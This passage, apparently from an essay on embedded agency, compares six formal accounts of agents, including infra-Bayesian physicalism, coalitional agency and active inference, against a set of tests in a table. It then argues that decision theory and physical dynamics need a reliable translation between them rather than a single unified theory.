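Very little of the proposal is formal yet. Ngo defines a part as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, but consistency is a matter of degree. The central conjecture is that utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this combination of market, auction and vote. Nobody has stated this conjecture precisely enough to prove it. For the five-and-ten problem, Ngo suggests giving each option to a different part to evaluate, but doesn't say how the parts should reason about each other. Scale-freedom may also be wrong. Evolution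 makes the cells of an animal succeed or fail together far more than the members of a crowd, so we should expect more conflict in the crowd.

### The candidates compared

The table covers the two proposals above and four other accounts. "Universe mixtures" refers to the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, and "free energy" refers to both the free energy principle and active inference.

| Test | Universe mixtures | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Coalitional agency | Optimizing systems | POMDP interpretations | Free energy |
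| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the agent | No: fixed actions and percepts | Partly: locates a program someone supplies | No: vague definition of a part | Partly: finds the whole system, not the agent in it | No: fixed inputs and outputs | Partly: a blanket can also surround a room |
| Beliefs that fit, with a guarantee | Partly: forecasts converge, but no ordinary program can run the agent | Partly: bounds for repeated simple choices only | Open: guarantees for the market and auction, not the whole | No beliefs | Partly: consistent, but perhaps false | Partly: correct only on average |
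| Ranks untaken acts | Yes, though errors about untried acts can last | Yes, with the same weakness | Open | No: gives futures, not values | Only through the modeller's POMDP | Only through the designer's model |
| Copies and predictors | Partly: uses EDT, so it won't pet the kitten | Yes for exact copies, open for near-copies | Open: the parts face the same dilemma | No: doesn't say which comparison matters | No: a copy can appear only as an effect of the act | No: a copy breaks the blanket |
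| Changes to parts | No: left out on purpose | Partly: describes damage, but learning needs intact memory | Open: parts can gain or lose influence | Yes: damage is one more disturbance | No: random faults can erase every belief | No: the same variables always count as inside |
| Rules behaviour out | Partly: in repeated games with known payoffs | Only if someone fixes the prior and the loss first | Open | Yes, if someone names target and basin first | No: fits any deterministic machine | No: either habit in the five-and-ten problem is "optimal" |
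| Relates advice to physics | Partly: assumes the agent will carry out its plan | Yes: scores the policy the program carries out | Open | No advice to relate | Yes: compares each output with the best one | No: treats what is typical as what is preferred |

The verdict on ruling behaviour out holds for infra-Bayesian physicalism even though its score g separates good programs from bad ones. A modeller who can choose the loss afterwards can set it to 0 for whatever the program in fact outputs and to 1 for anything else. The program then does as well as possible, just as the rock did when the modeller could choose its utility function. The "yes" for optimizing systems is generous, since the billiard table qualifies as one when the target is "all balls at rest".

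The requirements in the rows on beliefs and on changes to parts are hard to meet together. The optimizing-systems account handles damage best but doesn't include beliefs, and the strongest theorems about beliefs don't cover damage. Guarantees about learning normally assume that one agent keeps updating by the same rule, but damage can change that rule. An account that meets both requirements would need a theorem about agents whose learning rule can itself be damaged.

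### Whether a single account is needed

One can also reject the project of unification, on the grounds that decision theory concerns what an agent should do and dynamics concerns what will happen. A chess programmer needs a theory of good moves and an engineer needs a theory of the chip, but neither needs a theory that combines them. On this view, table entries such as "No beliefs" and "No advice to relate" aren't failures, because a description of a basin of attraction doesn't have to give advice.

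The strongest reply is that the two questions depend on each other when the agent is embedded. Whether the man in Damascus ever finishes deliberating depends on his step size, which is a fact about how his brain works. Whether a driver should plan to drive home depends on what wine will do to her judgement. A defender of separation can treat the wine's effect as an input to the decision, like the weather, because it doesn't depend on which plan she is now considering. The man's case can't be handled this way, because his estimate of where Death is waiting changes as he deliberates. His calculation is one of the physical events it has to describe, so he can't finish describing the world before deciding.

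This reply supports a weaker conclusion than unification. The chess programmer and the engineer can keep their separate theories until the chip overheats, when they need to know which moves the damaged machine will make. For that, they need a reliable translation between the two descriptions at the points where one affects the other (the seventh test), but not a single set of concepts that does both jobs.
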